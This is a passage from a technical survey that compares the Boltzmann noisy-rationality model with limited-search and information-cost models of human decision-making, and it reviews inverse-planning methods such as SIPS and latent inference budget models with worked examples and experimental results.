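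An economist who fitted a discount function to this person's choices would recover that same curve, even though the person doesn't discount at all. Testing whether better foresight makes people more patient should distinguish the two explanations. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova in which people divided a task between now and later, and those who first had an hour to think chose more patiently. They also cite Blanchard and Hayden, whose monkeys seemed to discount by 10% per second in an abstract computer task but hardly at all in a foraging task with similar delays. An hour's wait may also let a temptation fade, which could explain the first result. The monkeys' behavior is harder to explain by a fixed taste for early rewards.

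Thinking longer does not correct a false belief. In another of Evans and colleagues' cases, a person who takes the longer route to the vegetarian café might have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop had closed. They could not learn of the closure by planning more carefully, but they could learn of it from a notice on the street corner. When someone errs because their search stopped early, a reminder of something they already know can be enough to correct the error.

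A person with limited attention may plan all the way to the goal but fail to consider a relevant object. In the driving task of *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, a simulated driver decides at the start which objects to keep in mind, weighing the value of the resulting plan against the effort of tracking each object. Some drivers also have a bias against noticing ice, on which the car slips sideways 40% of the time. A driver with a moderate bias crosses the first patch of ice and avoids the second, while one with a strong bias crosses both and risks hitting parked cars. Placing ice directly in front of the car, where a slip would mean an immediate crash, would help distinguish this error from looking too few steps ahead. A driver who looks only two steps ahead will steer around the ice, while one who has left ice out of the plan will still drive over it.

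Memory limits produce a different pattern of behavior, because people who forget may go back to check. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulates an agent that has to look at an object in one room, walk down a corridor and turn towards the matching object at the end. At every step, the agent has some chance of forgetting each sighting it has stored. It chooses well given what it still remembers and how likely it is to forget. With perfect memory, it looks once and walks to the right place. At a 40% chance of loss per step, it looks several times before leaving. At 70%, it sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to look again, and at 100% it guesses without looking.

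Return trips distinguish forgetting from limited search, because a person with a good memory and a short planning horizon has no reason to go back to check something they already know. The two problems also call for different kinds of help. Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated assistant that could remind the agent of what it had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell it which way to go. The assistant mostly left agents with good memories alone, gave reminders to moderately forgetful ones, and gave directions to those that would have forgotten a reminder immediately. A reminder of the object would do little for a person whose problem is limited search, since they would still have to work out what to do about it. All of these agents were simulated, and the inference method was given the correct form of forgetting, so the results don't show how well the approach would work on people.

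### Where noise comes back in

A strict depth limit, like the assumption of perfect rationality, gives some choices a probability of zero. A one-step planner never goes Right, so a single trip there rules out that budget. A limit on candidates likewise gives a probability of zero to any option that never comes to mind. Noisy evaluations avoid this problem for every option the person evaluates, provided the errors can be any size.

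The usual repair is to put the Boltzmann rule on top of the limited search:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q_n(s, a))

The person now chooses with some randomness based on the values they worked out, which may be wrong, instead of the true ones. With β = 0.5, someone who looks one step ahead goes Left 82% of the time, compared with 3% for someone who looks four steps ahead. Jacob and colleagues use this form in their maze, and Zhu and colleagues apply the same rule to values that follow from a faulty memory. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, planners carry out each plan exactly, but the size of the search budget and the order of the search are random, and the observer's view of the person may also be noisy.

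With noise added, an observer has to estimate two quantities, and one choice isn't enough to determine both. A person who goes Left once might look one step ahead and rarely slip, or look four steps ahead and slip often. Many trips are more informative. If the person goes Left 82% of the time, no nonnegative β can explain it when n is 4 and the rewards are 3 and 10.

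## When a limited budget and random error predict the same choices

A person who runs out of time to think and a person who makes random slips can choose in exactly the same way. If people can see every option and only have trouble judging how good each one is, a smaller budget has much the same effect as a smaller β in the random-error model. This holds for several kinds of budget, including a penalty on information, a number of samples, and an amount of evidence to collect before choosing.

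### A price on information

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe a person who starts with a default probability of choosing each option, p₀, before any thought. Thinking shifts these probabilities towards better options, but it takes effort. They assume that the effort of singling something out depends only on how probable it was beforehand, that less probable things take more effort, and that the effort of successive steps adds up. The only measure of effort with these properties is −(1/β) log p, where p is the earlier probability. Halving a set of equally likely options therefore always takes the same effort, whether from eight to four or from two to one.

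A person who moves from p₀ to new probabilities p then maximizes expected value minus the average cost:

Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log(p(a) / p₀(a))

Here U(a) is the true value of option a. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero gives

U(a) − (1/β) [log(p(a) / p₀(a)) + 1] + λ = 0

where λ is the multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Solving for p(a) gives

p(a) = p₀(a) exp(β U(a)) / Σ_b p₀(b) exp(β U(b))

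If every option has the same default probability, p₀ cancels and the result is the Boltzmann model. The algebra is nearly the same as in the maximum entropy derivation, but the entropy term now describes the person's effort rather than what an observer doesn't know. 1/β is the utility subtracted for each unit of that effort.

Suppose the restaurant is 2 points better than the café, β is 1, and the walker has no default. The walker chooses the restaurant 88% of the time. Choosing it every time would gain another 0.24 points on average but take another 0.37 points of effort, so the walker does better by sometimes choosing the café.

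Working out the ideal amount of thought would be harder than making the original choice. Ortega and Braun avoid this problem by assuming that the person draws options at random, keeps the best so far, and stops when resources run out. They prove that β then acts like the number of draws, with a gap that shrinks exponentially as the draws increase. But with that many draws, both rules pick the best option almost every time, so we learn little from the proof about small budgets.

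With small budgets, the two rules can differ sharply. In the surgeon example, a person who draws five candidates errs equally often whatever the stakes, because the result of random draws depends only on how the options rank. The formula's error rate depends on how far apart the options are in value, so it falls quickly as the stakes rise.

### Choosing what to find out

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derive the default probabilities that Ortega and Braun take as given. In their model, a person has beliefs about how good each option might be and decides what to learn before choosing. The person may ask about anything, in any detail, but loses utility in proportion to the expected drop in uncertainty, measured by entropy. This is roughly a fixed loss per yes-or-no question.

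Learning two different things that lead to the same choice wastes effort, so the best plan has at most one possible conclusion per option. That reduces the problem to picking the probability of each option in each situation, and the solution is

P(a | v) = P₀(a) exp(β v(a)) / Σ_b P₀(b) exp(β v(b))

where v lists the actual values of the options and 1/β is the price of information. P₀(a) is the person's average probability of choosing a across all the situations they consider possible. If the options look alike beforehand, the P₀ terms are equal and the ordinary Boltzmann model follows.

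If the options don't look alike, the two can differ sharply. Suppose the walker knows the café well and believes that a new restaurant is either 1 point better or 1 point worse. It is in fact better, and β is 1. Solving Matějka and McKay's equations for several starting beliefs gives these probabilities:

| Walker's belief that the restaurant is better | Chance of going there |
|---|---|
| 50% | 73% |
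| 40% | 52% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 25% | 0% |

The ordinary Boltzmann model gives 73% in every row, because the true difference in value never changes. When the walker's belief is below about 27%, finding out isn't worth the effort, so the walker always eats at the café.

Beliefs also remove the duplicate problem, because a walker who knows that both doors of the café lead to the same food treats them as one option. A new option can also make an existing one more likely to be chosen, by giving the person a reason to investigate. Suppose the restaurant is better only if a certain chef still works there, and the walker thinks this too unlikely to check. Then a food stall opens that will be superb if the chef has moved to it and awful otherwise. The walker now has a reason to ask where the chef is, and may go to the restaurant after learning that the chef never left. The Boltzmann model and other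 random-utility models can't produce this effect.

Whether one β fits every decision also depends on the kind of budget. If each unit of information lowers people's utility by a fixed amount, they learn more when more is at stake, and a single β covers both large and small decisions. Matějka and McKay point out that the effect of a fixed capacity varies from one problem to the next. If every value doubles, a person with a fixed capacity makes the same choices as before because the best use of that capacity hasn't changed, so an observer would have to halve β to match those choices.

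### A fixed number of samples

Next, suppose the person judges each option by averaging k noisy evaluations. Two options differ in value by 0.5, and each evaluation has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of √(2/k), so the chance of choosing correctly is

P(correct) = Φ(0.5 / √(2/k)) = Φ(0.354 √k)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For each k, solving 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5β)) = P(correct) gives the β with the same error rate.

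| Samples per option (k) | Correct choices | Matching β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 1.13 |
| 4 | 76% | 2.31 |
| 16 | 92% | 4.92 |

β grows roughly with the square root of the number of samples, k, and is about 1.13 √k when choices are nearly even. This approximation becomes less accurate as mistakes become rare, because the normal curve has thinner tails than the logistic curve. With 64 samples, the matching β is 12.1, about a third more than the approximation gives.

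For the same reason, a β fitted to one pair of options won't fit every other pair. When two options differ by 2 points, the sampling model with k = 4 predicts an error 0.2% of the time, while the Boltzmann model with β = 2.31 predicts one 1% of the time. An observer would need a lot of data to notice that difference, so the two models are nearly interchangeable for choices of this kind.

### Evidence up to a threshold

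A person might instead keep sampling until the evidence clearly favors one option. Psychologists call this the drift-diffusion model and use it mainly for quick choices between two options. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2020), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, write the change in the evidence Z for option a over option b as

dZ = [v(a) − v(b)] dt + √2 dW

The first term moves the evidence towards the better option at a rate equal to the difference in value, and the second adds random noise. The person chooses a if Z reaches a threshold c, and b if it reaches −c. If Z starts at zero and Δ stands for v(a) − v(b), the probability of choosing a is

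P(a) = (1 − exp(−cΔ)) / (1 − exp(−2cΔ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−cΔ))

This is exactly the Boltzmann model, with the threshold c in place of β. A more cautious person sets a higher threshold, which takes longer to reach and produces fewer errors.

One unit of time here carries as much noise as one sample of each option in the table above, so the two budgets are comparable. When the values differ by 0.5, getting 76% of choices right takes an average of 2.4 units of time under the threshold rule and four samples per option under the fixed rule. The threshold saves time because the person can stop early when the evidence is clear. The average time is at most c²/2 and approaches that limit when the options are nearly equal, so for close choices β again grows roughly with the square root of the time spent.

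The exact match requires a constant threshold. Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues write in *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model* (2019) that a constant threshold is optimal if noise and the cost of time are constant and the person knows how far apart the options are but not which is better. People choosing lunch, for example, rarely know how far apart the options are. In the model in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), the person is unsure of this difference, so they take a long stretch of inconclusive evidence as a sign that the options are about equally good and become more willing to stop. Close choices then tend to end at lower thresholds than easy ones, and no single β describes both.

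With more than two options, the person can compare them in pairs, keeping the current favorite unless a challenger beats it. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (Baldassi, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2023) limits the number of comparisons and shows that choices approach the Boltzmann rule as the limit rises. Suppose one option out of ten is a point better than the rest, c is 3, and the person picks the first favorite and each challenger at random. The best option wins any single comparison 95% of the time. The person ends up choosing it 43% of the time after five comparisons, 67% after twenty, and 69% after a very large number, which is also the Boltzmann figure for β = 3. More comparisons never make the choice perfect, because each one has a small chance of replacing the best option with a worse one.

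### What breaks the match

These results hold only if the person knows every option, evaluates each one without bias, and uses the budget only for information. If any of these conditions fails, the limited-budget and random-error models predict different choices.

Hidden options limit how often a person can choose well. If the restaurant comes to mind on 60% of days, the walker can go there on at most 60% of days, however good it is. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of going there approaches 100% as the restaurant improves. Weighting by p₀ doesn't help when an option's default probability is zero, because its probability then stays at zero. The cost formula assigns an infinite penalty to moving to such an option, which Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025) count as a drawback in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*. In Matějka and McKay's model, the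 person knows of every option and lacks only details about them.

Biased evaluations can make extra thought harmful. In the sampling example, one option is better by 0.5. If the person uses a rule of thumb that undervalues that option by 1, the evaluations favor the worse option by 0.5 on average. Averaging more evaluations then makes the person choose correctly less often, from 36% of the time with one sample to 24% with four and 8% with sixteen. No positive β fits any of these figures.

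A default option shifts the odds by an amount that doesn't depend on value:

log(p(a) / p(b)) = β (U(a) − U(b)) + log(p₀(a) / p₀(b))

If the walker goes to the café 90% of the time by default, and the restaurant is 2 points better with β = 1, the chance of choosing the restaurant falls from 88% to 45%. An observer who ignored the default would conclude that the walker slightly prefers the café. Larger differences in value would reveal the mistake, because they increase the first term without changing the second. In the drift-diffusion model, a default corresponds to starting closer to one threshold, which has a similar but not identical effect.

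Changing one's mind may also be harder the further one moves. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh examined data from a game in which four players each decided how many of 40 tokens to put into a shared pot. Each token returned only 0.4 to the player who gave it, so giving nothing earned the most money. Players drifted towards giving nothing over 20 rounds, but most changed their contribution by fewer than five tokens at a time, about as often upwards as downwards. An information cost is the same for a move from 20 tokens to 21 as for a move from 20 to 0 if both were equally likely beforehand. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh instead propose a cost that grows with distance. They compared ways of measuring the changes but did not test how well each cost predicts choices. Some players may also have given tokens out of generosity.

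Differences in search difficulty show most directly that information and effort are not the same. Picking one chess move out of 32 equally likely ones takes as much information as five yes-or-no answers, whether the move gives checkmate at once or wins a piece ten moves later. A measure of effort based on information is therefore the same for both moves, although the second is far harder to find.

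Difficulty also changes what happens when people get more time. In Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' version of the Boltzmann rule, a longer deadline only raises β. So if some thought makes a person favor an option more than they did in a snap judgment, further thought can't make them favor it less than they did at the start. Limited search allows this reversal. In the earlier choice between Left and Right, a person with no time to think might toss a coin, but they would choose Left after looking one step ahead and Right after looking four steps ahead.

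Sequences of choices raise a further problem, because people may plan around their own limits. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, describe a captain who values port A at 10 and port B at 5, but whose best route to A passes close to sharks, valued at −100. The captain heads for B because they know they are prone to mistakes. A penalty for processing information produces the same choice in a simplified version. Suppose the route to A requires one more choice between two turnings, one of which leads to the sharks, and β is 0.1. Taking the safe turning almost every time requires about log 2 / 0.1, or 6.9 points, of effort, so the route to A is worth only 3.1, less than the 5 for B.

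The captain now chooses B 55% of the time. A Boltzmann model based on Q would instead give A a 62% chance, because Q doesn't subtract the effort of choosing well later. In tasks with several steps, the Boltzmann model matches the captain's choices only if an observer replaces Q with a value that subtracts the effort of future thinking. Çelikok and colleagues prove that IRL methods assuming optimal behavior would rule out the captain's true reward function, even with unlimited data.

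### Is Boltzmann rationality already a theory of bounded rationality?

Some researchers argue that no alternative to the Boltzmann model is needed, because it already describes people with limited resources. In Ortega and Braun's version of this argument, *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), a decision-maker weighs the value of an action against the resources needed to find it. On this view, leaving out the details of how people think is an advantage, since an observer seldom knows them. Researchers still use the model this way. For example, *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) cites Ortega and Braun for a similar rule, in which choices depend more strongly on a person's beliefs as observations accumulate.

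The number of ways to derive the formula also supports it. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, lists six independent derivations, from fields including psychology, economics and information theory, and adds a seventh. But Pitis's own derivation concerns how an artificial agent should choose, and it assumes that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values. This assumption fails when one option is harder to find. Pitis also notes that with only two options, the assumption allows any increasing curve, including the normal curve from the sampling example.

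Jacob and colleagues reply that the formula leaves out the effort of finding an action. In the formula, an action's probability depends on its true value and not on how hard that value is to estimate, so the model must make the same prediction whether the orange star in their maze is easy or hard to find.

The problem appeared in an experiment with simulated agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead. When a Boltzmann model was fitted to their behavior, β did not differ significantly between agents, so it did not measure how far they searched. The Boltzmann model predicted 20% of their next actions correctly, compared with 44% for a model that inferred each agent's search budget. The budget model had an advantage because the agents were simulated to follow it. But models that assumed the same fixed search depth for every agent predicted only 5% and 16% correctly, worse than the Boltzmann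 model, even though they also attributed errors to limited search.

The formula could reproduce the maze behavior if p₀ were lower for harder options, or β lower for harder situations. Ortega and Braun do allow β to differ at each point in a decision tree. But the observer could set these values only after seeing which choices the agents got wrong. Predicting errors in a new maze would require some account of what makes a search hard, which the formula does not supply.

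The Boltzmann model therefore describes bounded rationality in people who can see all their options and need only judge them. It may fit someone comparing two sandwiches on a counter well, but it doesn't fit the walker who hasn't thought of the restaurant around the corner.

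## Methods that infer the goal and the search budget together

An observer who allows for limited search has to specify how the person searches. One approach is to write down a planning procedure with a budget, run it for each goal the person might have, and see which goals produce the observed behavior. Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues introduced in 2020, simulates many planners with randomly drawn budgets and keeps those whose plans match what the person does. Jacob and colleagues' latent inference budget model instead adds up the probability of each action over all the budgets the person might have used.

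### Simulating a planner that stops early

SIPS needs a list of possible goals and a model of how someone would pursue each. The model is the planner described earlier, with a budget of n states that can be examined in a search. The modeled person searches until they find the goal or use up the budget, heads for the last state they picked, then draws a new budget and searches again.

The budget comes from a negative binomial distribution. After each state, the person is tempted to give up with probability 1 − q, and they stop at the r-th temptation. In most of their tests, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set r = 2 and q = 0.95, which gives

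P(n) = (n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ × 0.05²

The average budget is then 38 states. About 10% of searches stop before the tenth state, and about 4% reach 100 states. If r were 1, the most likely budget would be zero, which would be odd for someone pursuing a goal.

The search itself is a noisy version of A*, a standard algorithm for finding short routes. For each state it could examine next, A* adds the steps needed to get there, c(s), to a guess at the steps remaining, h(s). It then examines the state with the lowest total, f(s). The person in SIPS picks the next state at random, with probability

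P(examine s) ∝ exp(−f(s) / τ)

This has the same form as the Boltzmann rule, but the randomness is in the order of the person's thoughts rather than their actions. The parameter τ sets how disorderly the search is. At τ = 0.1, the value used in most of the tests, a state that looks one step worse than another is about 22,000 times less likely to come next, so the search is nearly orderly.

Many of the resulting mistakes come from the guess h(s). In the mazes, h(s) is usually the distance to the goal along rows and columns, ignoring walls and locked doors, so states close to the goal look promising even when a locked door is in the way. Someone with a large budget will discover the door while planning, but someone with a small budget may set off first. The model separates effort from competence, since a person can search for a long time with poor guesses or briefly with good ones.

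### From plans back to goals

To infer the goal g from the observed states o, the observer would ideally consider every series of plans the person could have made:

P(g | o) ∝ P(g) × Σ P(plans | g) × P(o | plans)

SIPS approximates the sum with a particle filter because there are too many plans to list. Each particle is one hypothesis about the goal and the plan so far, such as "wants the blue gem and is heading for the key on the left". When a new observation arrives, the filter extends a particle's plan if it has run out, then multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of the observation under that plan. The probability of a goal is the total weight of the particles with that goal, divided by the total weight of all particles.

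The model allows for small errors in what the observer sees, so one wrong prediction greatly reduces a particle's weight but doesn't eliminate it. With the settings Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used, placing the person one square to the left of their observed position cuts a particle's weight by a factor of about 3,000 relative to a particle with the correct position.

After a while, a few particles hold most of the weight. The filter then copies the heavy particles and drops the light ones, which can remove a goal that later turns out to be correct. Two repair moves can bring it back. One gives a particle a new goal, favoring goals near the person's current position. The other finds roughly where the particle's plan departed from the observed route and plans again from there. A standard acceptance rule keeps these moves from distorting the probabilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues needed the moves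 for behavior with serious mistakes, but left them out of their main accuracy tests because the moves are slow and hard to tune.

SIPS saves a lot of computation by planning only as far ahead as its simulated people do. A Boltzmann observer has to work out action values for every possible goal before the person moves, and one of the test problems has about 10³⁰ states.

SIPS infers the goal while treating the search budget as uncertain, but it does not estimate how much a particular person plans. The researchers fix the parameters r and q in advance, and each particle draws its budgets from the resulting distribution.

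### The wasted key

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main example is a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. An agent moves through a maze to collect one of three colored gems, some of which are behind locked doors. Each key can be used only once, so a bad decision can make a gem permanently unreachable.

In one run, the agent picks up a key and walks past the door that leads to the red gem. It ignores two more keys at the bottom of the maze and uses its only key on the first door on the way to the blue gem. A second locked door is behind the first, so the agent is stuck.

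SIPS gives all three gems similar probabilities when the agent picks up the key. The red gem becomes unlikely once the agent has passed its door. The blue gem becomes the most likely goal as the agent turns towards the blue gem's first door, two steps before it wastes the key. A short search guided by distance would often end near the blue gem, because the guess h(s) ignores doors. An agent that wants the blue gem is therefore fairly likely to waste the key, much more so than an agent that wants another gem.

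A Boltzmann observer watching the same run infers that the agent wants the red gem. This is partly because a discount factor of 0.9 per step makes nearby gems more valuable than distant ones. Stepping towards a gem instead of away from it gains about 0.12 if the gem is five steps away, but only about 0.03 if it is twenty steps away. The observer therefore treats a step towards several gems as stronger evidence for the nearest one than for the others. Once the key is gone, no gem is reachable, and every action has a value of zero whichever gem the agent wants. The agent's later actions don't change the observer's probabilities, so red remains the most likely goal.

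An observer using the Boltzmann model could avoid the discounting problem by subtracting one point per step instead, so that a wasted step loses the same amount at any distance from the goal. The problem with dead ends is harder to avoid, because an observer who assumes that the agent knows the true values must treat a fatal mistake as a random slip.

The methods also differ when the agent makes a mistake it can undo. In another run, the agent takes one key, opens a door, and then goes back for a second key that it needs for the blue gem. SIPS first favors the yellow gem and switches to blue soon after the agent turns around. The Boltzmann observer keeps favoring yellow for some time because, if errors are random, an agent that wants the yellow gem may turn back by chance.

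### Agreement with human observers

In a pilot study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed ten runs of the puzzle to eight people (five, according to their supplement). Six of the runs contained notable mistakes or failures. Every six steps, the participants rated how likely each gem was to be the goal. Across all runs, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with the Boltzmann observer. In the run where the agent went back for a second key, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80.

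The sample was very small, and the researchers had designed the runs to include the kind of mistake SIPS can explain. Some of the gap may also come from the discount factor. The ratings show how people interpret someone else's behavior, not how they plan their own. Observers might assume that other people plan a few steps ahead even if those people don't.

The results are less favorable to SIPS on how often it identifies the right goal. The researchers tested it on four problems: driving a taxi passenger to the right place, Doors, Keys & Gems, stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, and attacking computer servers. They compared it with two Boltzmann observers. The standard one estimated action values by sampling states from the whole problem. The informed one was given all the test runs in advance and worked only on states that appeared in them, which would be impossible in real use. The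 table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of a run.

| Problem | Possible goals | SIPS | Standard Boltzmann | Informed Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Block Words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The standard Boltzmann observer does no better than chance on two of the problems because it never finished working out the values. This is a drawback of the method, but it isn't evidence about whether random error describes mistakes well. The informed observer is a better test of that, and it beat SIPS on all four problems at this stage. After only a quarter of a run, SIPS was ahead on three of the four. Late in the run, SIPS also gave the true goal a higher probability than the informed observer did on three of them, such as 90% against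 45% in Block Words.

A third rival method, which did better still, makes a plan's probability fall exponentially with the number of extra steps it takes compared with the shortest plan, much like the trajectory form of the Boltzmann model. On runs with mistakes, it ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the run in 83% of the Doors, Keys & Gems cases and in every case on the other three problems. SIPS did so in 70% of the Doors, Keys & Gems cases and in between 67% and 97% of cases on the others. The rival method needed up to 30 times as much computation, and it assumes that the goal can still be reached. When the agent wastes its key, the method gives all three gems equal probability, even though it had already ruled out the red one.

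A model of random error over whole plans therefore accounts for detours well, and limited search has its clearest advantage when a mistake can't be undone. Most of the test problems did not allow such mistakes, so these accuracy figures largely leave out the situation SIPS handles best.

### Testing on other people's mistakes

SIPS's own model of a person generated the runs with mistakes in those accuracy tests, using the same values of r, q and τ that the observer assumed. A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' paper called this evaluation "circular" and compared it to generating data from one kind of statistical model, finding that the same kind fits best, and concluding that it is the right kind for data in general. The summary of the reviews also listed the assumption that the observer knows how the person plans as one of the main concerns about the method.

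The researchers responded by running SIPS on behavior from other sources. They again measured how often it ranked the true goal first after three quarters of a run.

| Source of the behavior | Doors, Keys & Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| SIPS's own model | 73% | 87% |
| An optimal planner | 80% | 80% |
| A Boltzmann agent | 58% | 82% |
| Five people | 79% | 73% |

All of these figures are well above chance, which is 33% for the gems and 20% for the words. The last row is the most relevant, because nobody knows what planning procedure the five people used. But the researchers reported no Boltzmann results for the same human runs, so we can't tell whether SIPS did better than the Boltzmann model. The experiment also saved a run once the person had reached the goal, so it may have left out the failed plans that would distinguish the two models most clearly.

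A wrong assumption about how a person estimates their distance from the goal can reduce accuracy more than a wrong assumption about their search budget. In Block Words, SIPS identified 77% of the goals when it used the same estimate as the simulated person, but 33% when it used a cruder one that only counts how many parts of the goal are missing. Assuming the wrong r or q, which set the budget, lowered accuracy by at most about 20 percentage points. An observer therefore needs to know something about how a person judges their progress, as well as how long they think.

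### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Alanqary and colleagues extended SIPS in 2021 to cover two sources of mistakes besides limited planning. A person may briefly pursue a garbled version of their goal, such as spelling "paer" when they mean "pear". They may also carry out a good plan badly, such as by dropping a block in the wrong place. The model gives both kinds of mistake a small fixed probability at each step, and the person can later notice a garbled goal and correct it.

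The researchers then repeated the comparison with human observers on a larger scale. They designed 16 runs of the gem puzzle and 16 of the block puzzle. Some runs contained mistaken plans, some contained mistaken actions, and some of the block runs contained mistaken goals. Participants earned more money the more probability they gave to the true goal. After exclusions, 18 participants remained for the gems and 27 for the blocks. The full model's correlation with their average judgments was 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the blocks, higher than the correlation for the Boltzmann model or any version with one kind of mistake removed.

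The results for each kind of mistake are more informative than the overall figures. When an agent locked itself out of reach of the red gem, participants recognized its goal as soon as it opened the first door. The Boltzmann observer shifted probability towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach. When an agent spelled "paer", participants guessed "pear", but the Boltzmann observer rated "reap" more likely because it is fewer moves away from "paer".

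But when the agent in the maze took a few false steps and corrected itself, models with only action errors matched people slightly better than the full model did. In the block puzzle, the Boltzmann model also did well on short-sighted plans. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that this was because the agent could undo these mistakes in only one or two moves, and such a short detour looks much like a slip. Likewise, in the example of the forgotten key, turning back after one step suggests a different explanation from turning back at the bus stop.

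The comparison was fairer than the one in 2020 in at least one respect, because each step lost one point and there was no discounting to favor nearby gems. The fitted β for the gem puzzle was 0.125, which makes an action that wastes one step about 88% as likely as the best one. This was the lowest value the researchers tried, so a lower β might have matched people better. Several of the full model's fitted settings were also at the edge of the range tried.

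A flexible model can match people only because it has more settings to adjust. In an earlier workshop version of the study, Alanqary and colleagues fitted the settings separately for every run and got correlations of 0.88 and 0.89. Using one set of values for each puzzle lowered these only slightly, so the good match did not depend on tuning the model to individual runs.

Participants sometimes inferred the actor's goal despite a mistake they hadn't noticed. When asked, they detected 81% of the mistakes in the gem puzzle and 70% in the block puzzle, but correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time.

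### When the list of goals is long

The experiments above all gave observers a short list of goals, but Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, asked 100 people to guess which English word someone was building from lettered blocks, with between 145 and 807 possible words in each case. The new model uses the mixed form, which applies a Boltzmann rule to values from a limited search, and no longer assumes that the builder carries out each plan exactly.

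The researchers tried search budgets from 5 to 500. Larger budgets generally matched the participants' guesses better, but they used 100 to keep the running time reasonable. A simple search outward from the current state matched people slightly better than A*. They suggest this is because people may not simulate the details of another person's search when there are many possible goals. In this task, participants' guesses were closer to those of an observer who assumes the builder plans fairly thoroughly but makes some random errors. This weakens the idea that people always assume others plan only a little way ahead.

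The limits were easier to see in the observers. A version of the model that kept only two candidate words at a time matched people better than one that weighed every possible word. Researchers still use SIPS in this kind of work. For instance, *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) used it to work out what an observer could learn about another agent's goal at each step, then compared its own model with human behavior.

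### Adding up over every budget

SIPS takes the distribution of budgets as given. Jacob and colleagues estimate it from behavior, along with the reward function. Their latent inference budget model gives an action the probability

P(a | s) = Σ_n P(n | η) × P(a | s; R, n)

Here η describes how often a person, or a group of similar people, uses each budget n. The second factor is the probability that someone with reward function R and budget n takes the action. The observer looks for the R and η that make the whole record of actions most probable.

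The earlier choice between Left, which gives a reward of 3 immediately, and Right, which gives 10 three steps later, illustrates the sum. With β = 0.5, a person who looks one step ahead goes Left 82% of the time, and one who looks four steps ahead goes Left 3% of the time. If a person uses each budget half the time, the probability of Left is about 42%. When they go Left, Bayes' rule gives a 97% chance that they looked only one step ahead that time. An observer who knows the rewards can learn from many such choices how often the person uses each budget.

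The model draws a new budget for every action, so for a given η, someone who stops early on one move is no more likely to stop early on the next. The model represents lasting differences between people only as different values of η.

To sum over budgets, the observer has to know what the person would do after one step of search, after two, and so on. Jacob and colleagues avoid most of this computation by requiring an anytime algorithm, a procedure that can stop at any point and still return a usable answer. In their definition, the search passes through a series of states f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. It can compute each state from the previous one in a fixed amount of time, and can choose an action from any of them.

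A search that runs for 100 steps also produces the answers for all the smaller budgets along the way. The observer records what the person would do at each step and adds up the results. This takes about as much computation as the 100-step search alone, whereas starting again for every budget would take 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps.

Using one search to get the results for every depth saves less time when each step takes much longer than the one before. If each state leads to three new ones, most of the work is in the last layer, and searching to every depth separately takes only about one and a half times as long as searching to the deepest alone. The observer also has to repeat the search whenever the estimated rewards change, because the person's choices depend on both the rewards and the search depth.

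### Mazes

The first of Jacob and colleagues' tests is the maze with simulated agents that look between 1 and 20 steps ahead. It has five exits with different rewards. Agents judge the states at the edge of their search with the formula

V(s) = Σ_i R_i exp(−d_i R_i) / Σ_i exp(−d_i R_i)

where R_i is the reward at exit i and d_i is the distance to it, ignoring walls. This is a weighted average of the rewards in which distant exits count for little. If an agent is one step from an exit worth 1 and two steps from an exit worth 2, and there are no others, the formula gives about 1.05. The better exit hardly affects the agent's judgment until it comes very close, so an agent with a short search often settles for the worse one.

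The budget model recovered the five agents' budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of their actions, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model. Both results come from data that the budget model itself generated, so they show that the method can work when its assumptions are correct.

Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors entirely to mistakes in the inferred rewards. Some errors would have occurred even with the correct rewards, since the agents chose their actions partly at random. But the explanation matters because only this test, of the three, required the observer to infer rewards. The researchers reported how well the method recovered the budgets, but not how close the inferred rewards were to the true ones. An observer who mainly wants to know what the agents value would need that comparison.

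### Describing colors

The second test uses human data from a game in which two players see the same three colors. The speaker knows which one is the target and describes it, and the listener has to pick it out. Speakers sometimes choose words that would be odd in another setting, such as calling a purple target "blue" to distinguish it from another shade of purple.

A speaker can choose a word by thinking about how the listener will interpret it. A literal speaker just names the color. A speaker who does one round of reasoning picks a description that would lead a literal listener to the right color, and a speaker can do further rounds. The search budget n is the number of rounds of reasoning. Jacob and colleagues compared this model with a Boltzmann model in which the number of reasoning rounds was fixed at one and β was fitted instead. They used data from 948 games with almost 47,000 rounds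 of play, and estimated a separate distribution of budgets, or of β, for each group of games.

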